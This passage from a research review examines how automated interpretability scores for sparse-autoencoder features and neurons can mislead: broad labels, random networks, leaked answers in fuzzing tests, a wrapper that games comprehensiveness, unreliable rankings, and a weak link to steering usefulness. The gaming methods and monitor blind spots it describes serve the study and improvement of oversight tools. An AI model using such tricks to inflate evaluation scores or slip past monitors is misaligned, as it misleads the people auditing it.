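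The comparison is much weaker when it comes to motives. An Italian assistant professor knew the thresholds, had a career at stake, and could add a self-citation in a minute. In interpretability the score rates a label, and the researcher choosing between labelling methods usually wants the better one and would be glad to hear that the score was misleading. Researchers still have some career incentive to raise the score, because a higher number can make a paper easier to publish. But most of the literature on research metrics is about people exploiting a rule, and that part applies poorly to interpretability.

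This is not very reassuring for interpretability research. Professors have scruples, and their co-authors, reviewers and editors may object to a padded reference list, which may be why the Italian effect was only around 10% and two professors in five showed no increase. An automatic search has no comparable restraint. If someone trains a model to write labels that score well, the training will reinforce whatever raises the score, including labels that score well only because the scorer is mistaken, even if nobody intends it. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that these effects matter more or less depending on how much optimisation power is applied to the proxy. By that reasoning, an honest research group with a lot of computing power could distort a measure more than thousands of ambitious professors did.

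An explanation score, unlike a language model's opinion of a paper, depends on the feature's real activity, so elegant wording alone does not raise it. But this checks only how well the explanation predicts that activity.

The biggest difference is that interpretability researchers can test their metrics experimentally. Nobody can observe how Italian research would have developed after 2012 without the thresholds, and specialists were still arguing in 2017 about what had happened to Australian research in the early 1990s. An interpretability group can score labels for a network that has learned nothing and check whether the scores are low. It can also give higher-scoring labels to one group of people and lower-scoring labels to another, then count how often each group succeeds at the same task.

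## Can a score be earned without a good explanation?

A label can be wrong and still get a perfect score, even when nobody is trying to game anything. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron in an image network that responds to pets. Their test set has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. Four possible labels would get these scores:

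| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision, because every dog and every cat activates it. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Of the three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other labels.

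Researchers often check a neuron's label by showing people the examples that activate the neuron most and asking whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so for a neuron that responds to pets, the label "animal" would score as well as "pet".

### Labels that are too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for any measure of label quality. Both start from a correct label, written out as a list of the inputs that fit it. The missing-labels test deletes half of the list at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds wrong inputs at random until the list has doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall by at least 0.001 in both cases. A measure passes if this happens for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones.

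Five of the 18 measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall into one number) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual measures for reporting detection and fuzzing scores, failed. When the label became too broad, balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of real neurons and AUC for only 59%.

When a feature is rare, a label can be much too broad and still get nearly perfect balanced accuracy. Suppose a feature is active on 10 texts out of 100,000, and a label fits those 10 and another 10 besides. The feature is inactive on half of the texts the label picks out. But the label still correctly rules out 99,980 of the 99,990 inactive texts, so its balanced accuracy is ½ (1 + 0.9999), or 0.99995. Its F1 is only 0.67. A perfect label would score 1 on both metrics.

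A real test uses far fewer texts. If it includes 50 inactive texts drawn at random, the chance that any of the 10 awkward texts is among them is about 0.5%, so the sloppy label will nearly always get the same score as the perfect one.

Pearson correlation passes the extra-labels test only when the test texts are a fair sample. It fails on OpenAI's mix of top and random texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The test set has five texts that strongly activate the neuron, all containing "2000", and five random texts. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, there is about a 99.5% chance that none of the five random texts does. The label then gets a perfect score, even though its precision is 0.5.

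Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose meaning they already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They checked how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where guessing scores about 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ordinary correlation scored highest, at 0.88, and correlation on the mixed sample scored 0.66. They had imitated broad labels by adding wrong inputs at random, and they got almost identical results when they used real broader categories instead.

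Many of the labels in use have this problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label.

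The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. The labels still contained some information, since labels assigned to random neurons got an F1 of zero, compared with 0.56 for the real ones. But among these 300 labels, the correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1. A weak correlation is partly to be expected because all of them scored between 0.8 and 1. But researchers usually have to choose between labels in this range, and a higher score there did not help them tell which label was more accurate.

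Vague wording in the labels makes this harder to fix. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That label could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings, so a scorer can interpret it generously.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A label can accurately describe a feature that isn't worth having. The scores might be high even for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

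Heap and colleagues replaced each model's trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token, and another randomised those as well. A third version used Pythia's own weights from before the first step of training. They then trained SAEs on the activity of these networks and the normal ones. Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE, mainly with fuzzing.

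In the largest model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained network, and the average score could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones.

The scores might have been high for everything, so Heap and colleagues added a control. They fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so the word "papers" had a different input vector each time it occurred. The scores fell nearly to chance.

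The control also points to a likely explanation. In a random network, the word "papers" still enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers turn it into roughly similar activity. An SAE can then learn a feature for that one word, and any label that mentions the word will predict the feature's activity well. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "papers", another on "trainers" and another on "Fest".

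Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. At every depth of the random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained network, features responded to more varied tokens in later layers, and some that responded to many different tokens still had high scores. These are presumably the features people hope to find, but the average score does not show them. Heap and colleagues do not claim to know exactly why random networks give such tidy results, but they suggest that language already has the sparse structure SAEs look for, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen it.

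So the high scores in a random network may well be correct in many cases. For example, if a feature is active on "papers", a label about the word "papers" describes it accurately. But a high average isn't evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned. An auditor looking for a hidden goal gains little from a list of accurately labelled single words.

This result is limited to one family of models, and the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work by Trenton Bricken and others, who found that the scores did separate trained from random networks with only one layer. But researchers mostly care about large models, where the gap was smallest.

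Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE rather than the language model. Their SAEs have separate encoder and decoder matrices. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B with either the decoder or the encoder frozen at random values. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

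GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, and a second copy used the labels to sort 50 active and 50 inactive texts. With one popular SAE design, the fully trained version scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score is not enough evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features.

This conclusion is right, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction rotate by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training might favour, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder has therefore learned quite a lot. More importantly, an explanation score depends only on when a feature is active, and the encoder in the soft-frozen version was free to learn that.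 Freezing the encoder is a more relevant test, and it did lower the score. Only about 30% of the features with random activation patterns scored above 0.7.

In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they trained four SAE designs on artificial activity generated from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four reconstructed the activity fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. If SAEs trained on real models behave similarly, they may miss a rare feature that an auditor needs, and no score for the other features' labels would reveal this.

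### Test items that give away the answer

Another way to get a high score is to exploit how the test was built. Researchers ran into this earlier with explanations of a different kind, which highlight the words in a text that mattered most to a model's decision. One standard measure of such highlights is

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed, the comprehensiveness is 0.3. A large drop suggests that the highlights included the words that mattered.

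However, a review with a tenth of its words missing doesn't read like a normal review, and a program can learn to tell the difference. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, trained such a detector and wrapped it around an existing model. The wrapper returns the model's usual answer for ordinary reviews but reports zero confidence when the detector recognises a review without its highlighted words, which raises the comprehensiveness in the example from 0.3 to 0.7.

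On a set of film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of one highlighting method from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing its highlights or the model's predictions on the original reviews. The score for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 scored by the best unmodified method tested.

Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a measure designed to resist cheating. Some systems pick out a few words and then classify the text from those words alone, so the choice of words can encode the answer. EVAL-X uses a separate model to catch this. Hsia and colleagues chose the words most typical of the label the classifier had already predicted and used no other information from the classifier. With ten words per review, the separate model was right 84% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% that EVAL-X did not flag the trick.

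They argue that nobody should look down on researchers for trying to raise a benchmark score, because that is what a benchmark is for. A benchmark is good if a serious effort to raise the score has to produce better technology. Both measures they attacked fail this standard.

Chen found a leak in the test data for explanation scores that, unlike that wrapper, apparently nobody created on purpose. It affects fuzzing, where the program that prepares the texts marks some of their tokens. In an active text, it marks every token where the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak for that text. An inactive text has no such tokens, so the program marks arbitrary ones. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the active texts, rounded up.

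That average includes weakly active tokens below the 30% line, which the program leaves unmarked in the active texts. Suppose a feature is active on three tokens in each active text, but only one of them reaches 30% of the peak. Each active text then gets one mark and each inactive text gets three, so anyone who knows this can sort the texts by counting marks. In the runs Chen studied, inactive texts averaged 3.6 marks and active texts averaged 1.9.

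Chen's rule is to answer "no" when a text has exactly the number of marks that the program gives to inactive texts, and "yes" otherwise. It uses neither the label nor the words of the text. On 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on the Neuronpedia website, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally scored those runs. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them and confirmed them by running a copy of the scoring code that Neuronpedia's server uses.

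The comparison favors the rule, because the rule requires the number of marks an inactive text gets, which the program calculated from the feature's true activity. No language model scorer has this information. Chen therefore tried a version that uses only the marks on all the texts in a run, without the correct answers, and marks as "yes" any text with fewer marks than the largest number in the run. This version scored 0.905. In a test on 500 new features that Chen had specified in advance, it scored 0.902, while the language models scored 0.844. It also scored higher on 27 runs for a Gemma model, but the difference was too uncertain to mean much.

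A simulator can also score well without a good explanation if the layout of the examples reveals where the feature is active. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 examples around the point where the feature is most active, so in 91% of them the peak is exactly in the middle. Always guessing the middle token gives a correlation of 0.73 with the true activity. OpenAI's published files list the five most active texts for each neuron first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for all others gives a correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations got 0.160. GPT-4 never saw the texts in this order, so it could not have used it, but the comparison shows how low a score of 0.160 is.

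### Whether the scorers use the leaks

Much of Chen's evidence suggests that the scorers mostly read the label rather than exploit the leak in the test data. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing texts so that inactive ones had the same pattern of marks as active ones. The counting rule dropped to 0.499, the same as guessing, while Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two models behind almost all of the stored scores, changed by only 0.001. The evidence is less clear for the other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active text when the middle token was unmarked, though such texts may also be harder to judge.

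Chen also built a clean test for simulation, using 64-token windows cut at random positions so that the peak could be anywhere in the window. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activity when it was given the real label, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 0.194 and 0.019. The correlations with the real label are modest, but they fall almost to zero with the wrong one, so a score can reflect the explanation itself.

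The leaks also don't seem to have reversed any published ranking. Jev ranked 49 features broadly similarly on the leaky and clean texts, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and the data did not meet the standard Chen had set in advance for evidence that the leak distorts rankings. But when Chen planted a similar cue in the clean texts, the same test did not detect it in any of 200 attempts. The planted cue had hardly changed the ranking, so there may have been little to detect, and nobody knows how large a distortion the test would catch. Chen concludes only that the level of a score on these data is poor evidence about the explanation, and that nobody has shown the published orderings to be wrong.

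Training a scorer on data like these is more worrying, because it would reward the scorer for counting marks or guessing the middle token. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's stored examples to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The model trained with labels did use them, since its score fell to 12% of the original when Chen left the label blank. But on the clean windows it scored only 0.193, so much of what it had learned was specific to how Neuronpedia prepares its examples.

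### What prediction leaves out

An engineer editing a model needs to know what a neuron or feature does to the output, as well as when it is active. To test whether labels help with this, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* copied neuron values from one run of GPT-2 XL into another. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The researchers reran this prompt but gave some neurons the values they had for the prompt "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001.

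They did this for neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. For most tasks, choosing neurons by the score of the relevant label worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so influential neurons existed, but choosing by label score did not find them.

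The neurons are part of the problem, because the researchers never found a task where changing one neuron was enough, and it usually took hundreds. SAE features might do better, but the usual editing test is hard to interpret. It checks whether someone can edit a model so that it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. Korznikov and colleagues got 0.72 on this test with a fully trained SAE, 0.73 with the soft-frozen one, and about 0.6 with completely random decoder directions. The test also uses training, not labels, to select which features to edit, so a good score wouldn't show that an engineer could choose the right feature by reading the labels.

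Monitoring can fail in a different way, because a feature for harmful requests may not be active on all of them. Looking at texts where it is active can't show which requests it misses. To measure how often features miss relevant texts, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write 10 similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They didn't give the model the feature's label, because in early trials labels made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. When they inspected the labels, they thought some were too general.

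They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. An alarm based on one of those 23 would miss at least four out of five of the texts it was meant to catch. Across all the features tested, the correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24.

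The new texts might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The participants judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Since these rates are similar, most of the failures seem to come from the features. One known cause is absorption, where a feature for mathematics stays inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate feature for algebra.

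About 6% of high-scoring features had a sensitivity of half or less, which is tolerable for browsing an SAE but poor for relying on a single feature as an alarm. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. According to Tian and colleagues, earlier work had found that larger SAEs get better explanation scores, so choosing an SAE by its explanation score could mean getting features that miss more of what their labels describe.

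The study also left out features that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and features that needed a long context to become active. These two filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. A feature that is active only when a model is misleading someone could easily be among them.

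## Are the scores steady enough to rank methods?

Before researchers can use explanation scores to rank labels, features or ways of training an SAE, the scores have to be reliable, meaning that they stay the same when only arbitrary choices in the measurement change, such as which random texts the scorer sees. A reliable score may still not be valid, meaning that it may not measure what people say it measures. For example, counting the letters in a label gives the same number every time, but doesn't show whether the label is right. If a feature's score varies at random, however, it can't be a good guide to that feature, whatever it was meant to measure.

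### Changing the pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues tested four scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) on SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the texts, which came from the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the SAEs), from C4 (another collection of web text), from Wikipedia or from computer code
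- the random draw, which picked ten of a feature's 100 most active texts, five times over
- the explainer, which was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, for which Gemini Flash rephrased each label three times without changing its meaning

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. To measure reliability they used the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between different features' scores, and σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's score when the pipeline changes. Suppose the standard deviation between features is 0.10. If each feature's own score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. If that standard deviation is 0.20, the ICC is 0.2. Van der Ben and colleagues call 0.75 or more good and anything under 0.5 poor. An estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero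 when features differ less than noise alone would make them differ.

In this table of their results, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
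| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection is the steadiest score overall. Fuzzing is the least steady, mainly because it changes even when the label is only reworded, although it is steadier than the others with new examples from the same texts. No score is reliable when either the examples or the texts change.

For one feature in Pythia, the simulation score varied widely even though the explainer described the feature in nearly the same words on all five draws, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. The texts used for the test must therefore have caused most of the variation in the simulation score, and comparing the labels would not have revealed any problem.

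Low reliability across different kinds of text can be reasonable, since a feature for legal language could correctly score worse on computer code. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which is harder to justify because both are general web text.

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation came from each of the four pipeline choices and how much from the design of the SAE. For every score on both models, the largest single pipeline choice accounted for more of the variation than the design did. Design accounted for 3% or less in seven of the eight combinations of score and model. The exception was detection on Apertus, where design accounted for 15% and the choice of texts for 46%.

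Even that exception is uncertain. A BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, averaged 0.70 on detection, while the two rival designs averaged 0.62. But the same SAE averaged only 0.62 in the experiment on explainers, which apparently used the same texts, explainer and scorer.

### Top-ten lists

People who want to steer a model or set an alarm have to pick particular features, and they will often look at the ones with the best scores. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore checked whether the top ten stayed the same. Two random lists of ten from about 240 features would share 0.4 features on average. With simulation, the lists from two different draws shared no more than that. With detection, they shared about twice that on Pythia, still fewer than one of the ten, and no more than chance on Apertus. Fuzzing did best, with about two shared features on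 Pythia. But when only the wording of the labels changed, about nine of the ten features with the best detection scores stayed on the list.

The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across all five draws. Someone who looked only at the average would think the measurement was working well.

Simulation's average score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 depending on the draw, although Van der Ben and colleagues say that averages are stable under most conditions. Such a wide range is odd, because random variation should nearly cancel out over more than 200 features. The five draws also ranked in the same order on both models, which would be very unlikely if they differed only by chance. Something must have shifted the scores of all the features together, perhaps the order in which the scorer saw the texts. A shift like this lowers the ICC, so the near-zero figures for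 simulation and purity probably exaggerate how randomly individual features move. It can't explain the top-ten lists, though, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

The tests were also short. Detection used about ten active and ten inactive texts per feature, with a yes or no answer for each, so one changed answer moved a score by 0.05. In the experiment on draws, the standard deviation between features was also about 0.05. Typical features were therefore about one answer apart, which is too close for twenty questions to rank them reliably. A longer test would probably do better. Fuzzing averages were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above guessing. In the Neuronpedia runs that Chen studied, the language models averaged 0.84, although leaked answers in the test items may have helped some of them. The poor fuzzing result may therefore reflect this version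 of the test more than fuzzing in general.

None of this justifies choosing features by a single run of a short test, as many people do. But explanation scores could still be made reliable.

### Three tests of a benchmark

Researchers also rank SAEs by measures other than explanation scores. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) combines eight measures and applies them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One of the designs, the Matryoshka SAE, has nested groups of features, each trained to reconstruct the activity without the features outside it. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures, despite slightly worse reconstruction than some other designs.

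*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six measures from the current version of SAEBench. Chanin also worked on SAEBench, so this is partly an audit of the author's own work. The three measures that need explaining all use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one concept from a model's activity or from SAE features.

Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, trained one to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. The test then sets the N features most associated with gender to zero and checks the probe on a balanced set of people:

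SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and an unbiased probe reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation, or TPP, comes from the same paper. It trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions, and removes the N features that matter most to one probe. The score is high if that probe gets much worse and the others don't.

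The last of the three tests uses 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The tasks include predicting whether a headline made the front page, whether a tweet is happy, and whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, the test picks the few features whose activity differs most between the two classes, trains a probe on only those features, and measures the probe's accuracy.

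Chanin first ran every measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The 113-dataset test with five features averaged 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the explanation score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. SCR with ten features removed was noisier, averaging 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008. TPP with ten removed averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so noise alone could easily double or reverse the gap between two TPP scores.

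A repeatable score can still be wrong, and with a real language model nobody knows the true features. So Chanin generated artificial activity from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 SAEs of five designs on it, each with 4,096 features. The true quality of each SAE was the average cosine similarity between its directions and the real ones they matched best. Probing did fairly well. With 16 features per probe, its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the kind of task, for concepts the SAEs could be expected to have learned at least partly. For TPP with ten features removed, the correlation was about zero. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten removed but −0.64 with 500 removed, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores at the second setting.

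Chanin also built a perfect SAE out of the true directions. Even at its usual setting of ten removed features, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one feature for a simple concept, so the test also removes nine unrelated features, which can only do damage.

This check was impossible for the explanation score, because artificial features have no meaning for a label to describe. Without this check, the score's steadiness across re-runs doesn't show whether it is accurate.

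### Scores that fall during training

For the third test, Chanin trained four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens and measured them at 28 points during training. A good measure should presumably rise as an SAE learns. TPP fell on all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more features. SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs even with ten removed, by 0.065 per billion tokens on one and 0.033 on the other.

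Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check in 2024, and both measures passed. When they removed up to 50 features, scores rose on average across five points in training. But they trained their SAEs on only about 200 million tokens, and Chanin left out the first 100 million when calculating the declines. Both results are right if scores rise quickly at first and then slowly fall. The declines show that extra training can lower the score, but Chanin goes a bit too far in saying that they make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. In a separate test, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both measures.

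SCR is hard to trust because it changes direction depending on how many features someone removes, and nobody knows the right number. Still, SAEs may really get worse at isolating concepts when they train for longer. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that something like this happens when SAEs get larger, because a broad feature splits into several narrow ones. Given this possibility and SCR's correlation of 0.65 on the artificial data, the case against SCR at the usual setting is weaker than Chanin's advice to avoid it altogether suggests, and weaker than the case against TPP.

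The 113-dataset test is probably the steadiest because it averages over more tasks. The older probing test in SAEBench uses five datasets, and SCR and TPP use two each. With one feature per probe, the standard deviation between runs was 0.009 for the five-dataset test and 0.001 for the larger one. If every dataset were equally noisy, going from 5 to 113 would cut the noise by a factor of about five. The rest of the reduction may come from tuning each probe by cross-validation, which makes the result depend less on how the probe was trained. The datasets are also fairly large, averaging 1,945 test examples.

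When Chanin shuffled the directions that an SAE uses to rebuild a model's activity, neither the probing score nor the explanation score changed, because neither is calculated from those directions. Yet an engineer who used the shuffled SAE to edit a model would get nonsense.

### Steady averages and unsteady features

Chanin found that the explanation score, averaged over 1,000 features, was one of the steadier measures. Van der Ben and colleagues looked at features one at a time and found the score so unsteady that a list of the best features could be a matter of chance. Both findings can be true, because an average can be steady even when the individual scores are not.

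If each feature's score moves independently by s from run to run, the average of n features moves by only s / √n. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 features in every run, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002, so each feature's score could typically have moved by 0.002 × √1000, or about 0.06. That is more than the gap between many of the features that van der Ben and colleagues were trying to rank. In their own detection results, too, the averages barely moved while the top-ten lists hardly overlapped.

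Psychologists know a version of this as the reliability paradox (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017). In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they are slower to name blue ink if the word is "red". *Reliability and statistical power* explains that this effect is easy to demonstrate with a small group, but one person's result often changes a lot when they take the test again. This makes the task poor for finding out who is slowed most.

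Chanin also changed much less. Only the random seeds varied, which is a milder disturbance than a new collection of texts or a different explainer. The steady average therefore supports comparisons within one pipeline, but it gives no reason to think that two research groups with different pipelines would get the same number. It is also little help to an auditor who depends on a single label.

### Claims that one SAE design beats another

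Average explanation scores can support a comparison of two designs if the same group scores both with the same pipeline, uses many features and finds a large gap. Many published gaps are small. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, for example, the fully trained SAE beat the soft-frozen one by only 0.02, with 200 features scored for each. If their scores were as noisy as Chanin's, each average would have a standard deviation of about 0.009, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

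Training also adds random variation. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three different seeds for each. The differences between versions clearly exceeded the variation between seeds on only 7 of 34 scores. Four of the seven were reconstruction measures, two were settings of the 113-dataset test, and the last came from the editing test that moves Paris to Japan. The explanation score was not among the seven, and the version that ranked first on it was not the same for all three seeds. On SCR at its usual setting, a different version ranked first with each seed. Researchers often make this kind of comparison when they tune a new design, and most of these measures can't show which version is better.

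The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is stronger than that, but weaker than "best on five of eight" suggests. Two of the five measures were SCR and TPP, and a third was the small probing test, which Karvonen and colleagues found did little to separate the designs. The Matryoshka lead on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, which the researchers attribute to small models representing concepts like professions less well. The size of the lead also depends partly on when training stops, because SCR fell with longer training on BatchTopK SAEs but not on Matryoshka ones. The other two measures were the editing test, where one of the main scores varied very little between runs, and a test for absorption, which Chanin did not audit. On absorption and SCR, nested designs like Matryoshka led by 30 to 40%, far more than the noise Chanin measured for SCR. Matryoshka SAEs may well separate concepts better,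 but the evidence comes from about two measures.

Unreliable scores also make groups look more alike than they are, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out. In the standard model of measurement error, the observed gap between groups, in standard deviations, equals the true gap times the square root of the reliability. The ICC for detection on Pythia was 0.18 when the draw changed, so a true gap of half a standard deviation would look like about 0.2. Van der Ben and colleagues' finding that design hardly affects the scores is therefore poor evidence that the designs are equally good. Some SAE designs could be considerably better than others, and a short test on a couple of hundred features might not show it.

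## Do explanations that score higher help more in use?

Explanation scores are popular partly because testing usefulness directly takes so much computing time. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports both measurements for the same SAEs. An explanation score took 8 to 12 minutes of computing per SAE, while a test of how well the SAE steered a model took 15 to 23 hours. A research group choosing among thirty SAEs will be tempted to compute only the explanation scores. That works if the SAEs with the best scores are also the best at steering.

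### Ninety SAEs

The steering test comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models. It takes a feature's label as the target, for example "Golden Gate Bridge". The language model answers everyday instructions while a program steers it with that feature. A second language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

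S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. This penalizes crude steering, because it is easy to make the model mention the bridge in every answer if you steer so strongly that the answers stop making sense.

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). Each set of 30 covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token out of 16,384. For the explanation score, they used SAEBench's detection test, whose average is fairly steady from run to run. The test uses 14 short windows of text per feature, four where the feature is active and ten chosen at random. The score is the share of windows the scorer classifies correctly, averaged over 100 features per SAE. They then used the same 100 features and labels in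 the steering test.

To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Over all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, τ was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means the SAE with the better explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Some agreement is expected because both tests depend on the same labels. If a label is wrong, the scorer mispredicts the feature's activity, and steering with the feature produces a concept other than the one the label names.

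### What choosing by score gains

If explanation scores and steering scores together follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-variable version of a bell curve), τ converts into an ordinary correlation:

r = sin(πτ / 2) = sin(π × 0.298 / 2) ≈ 0.45

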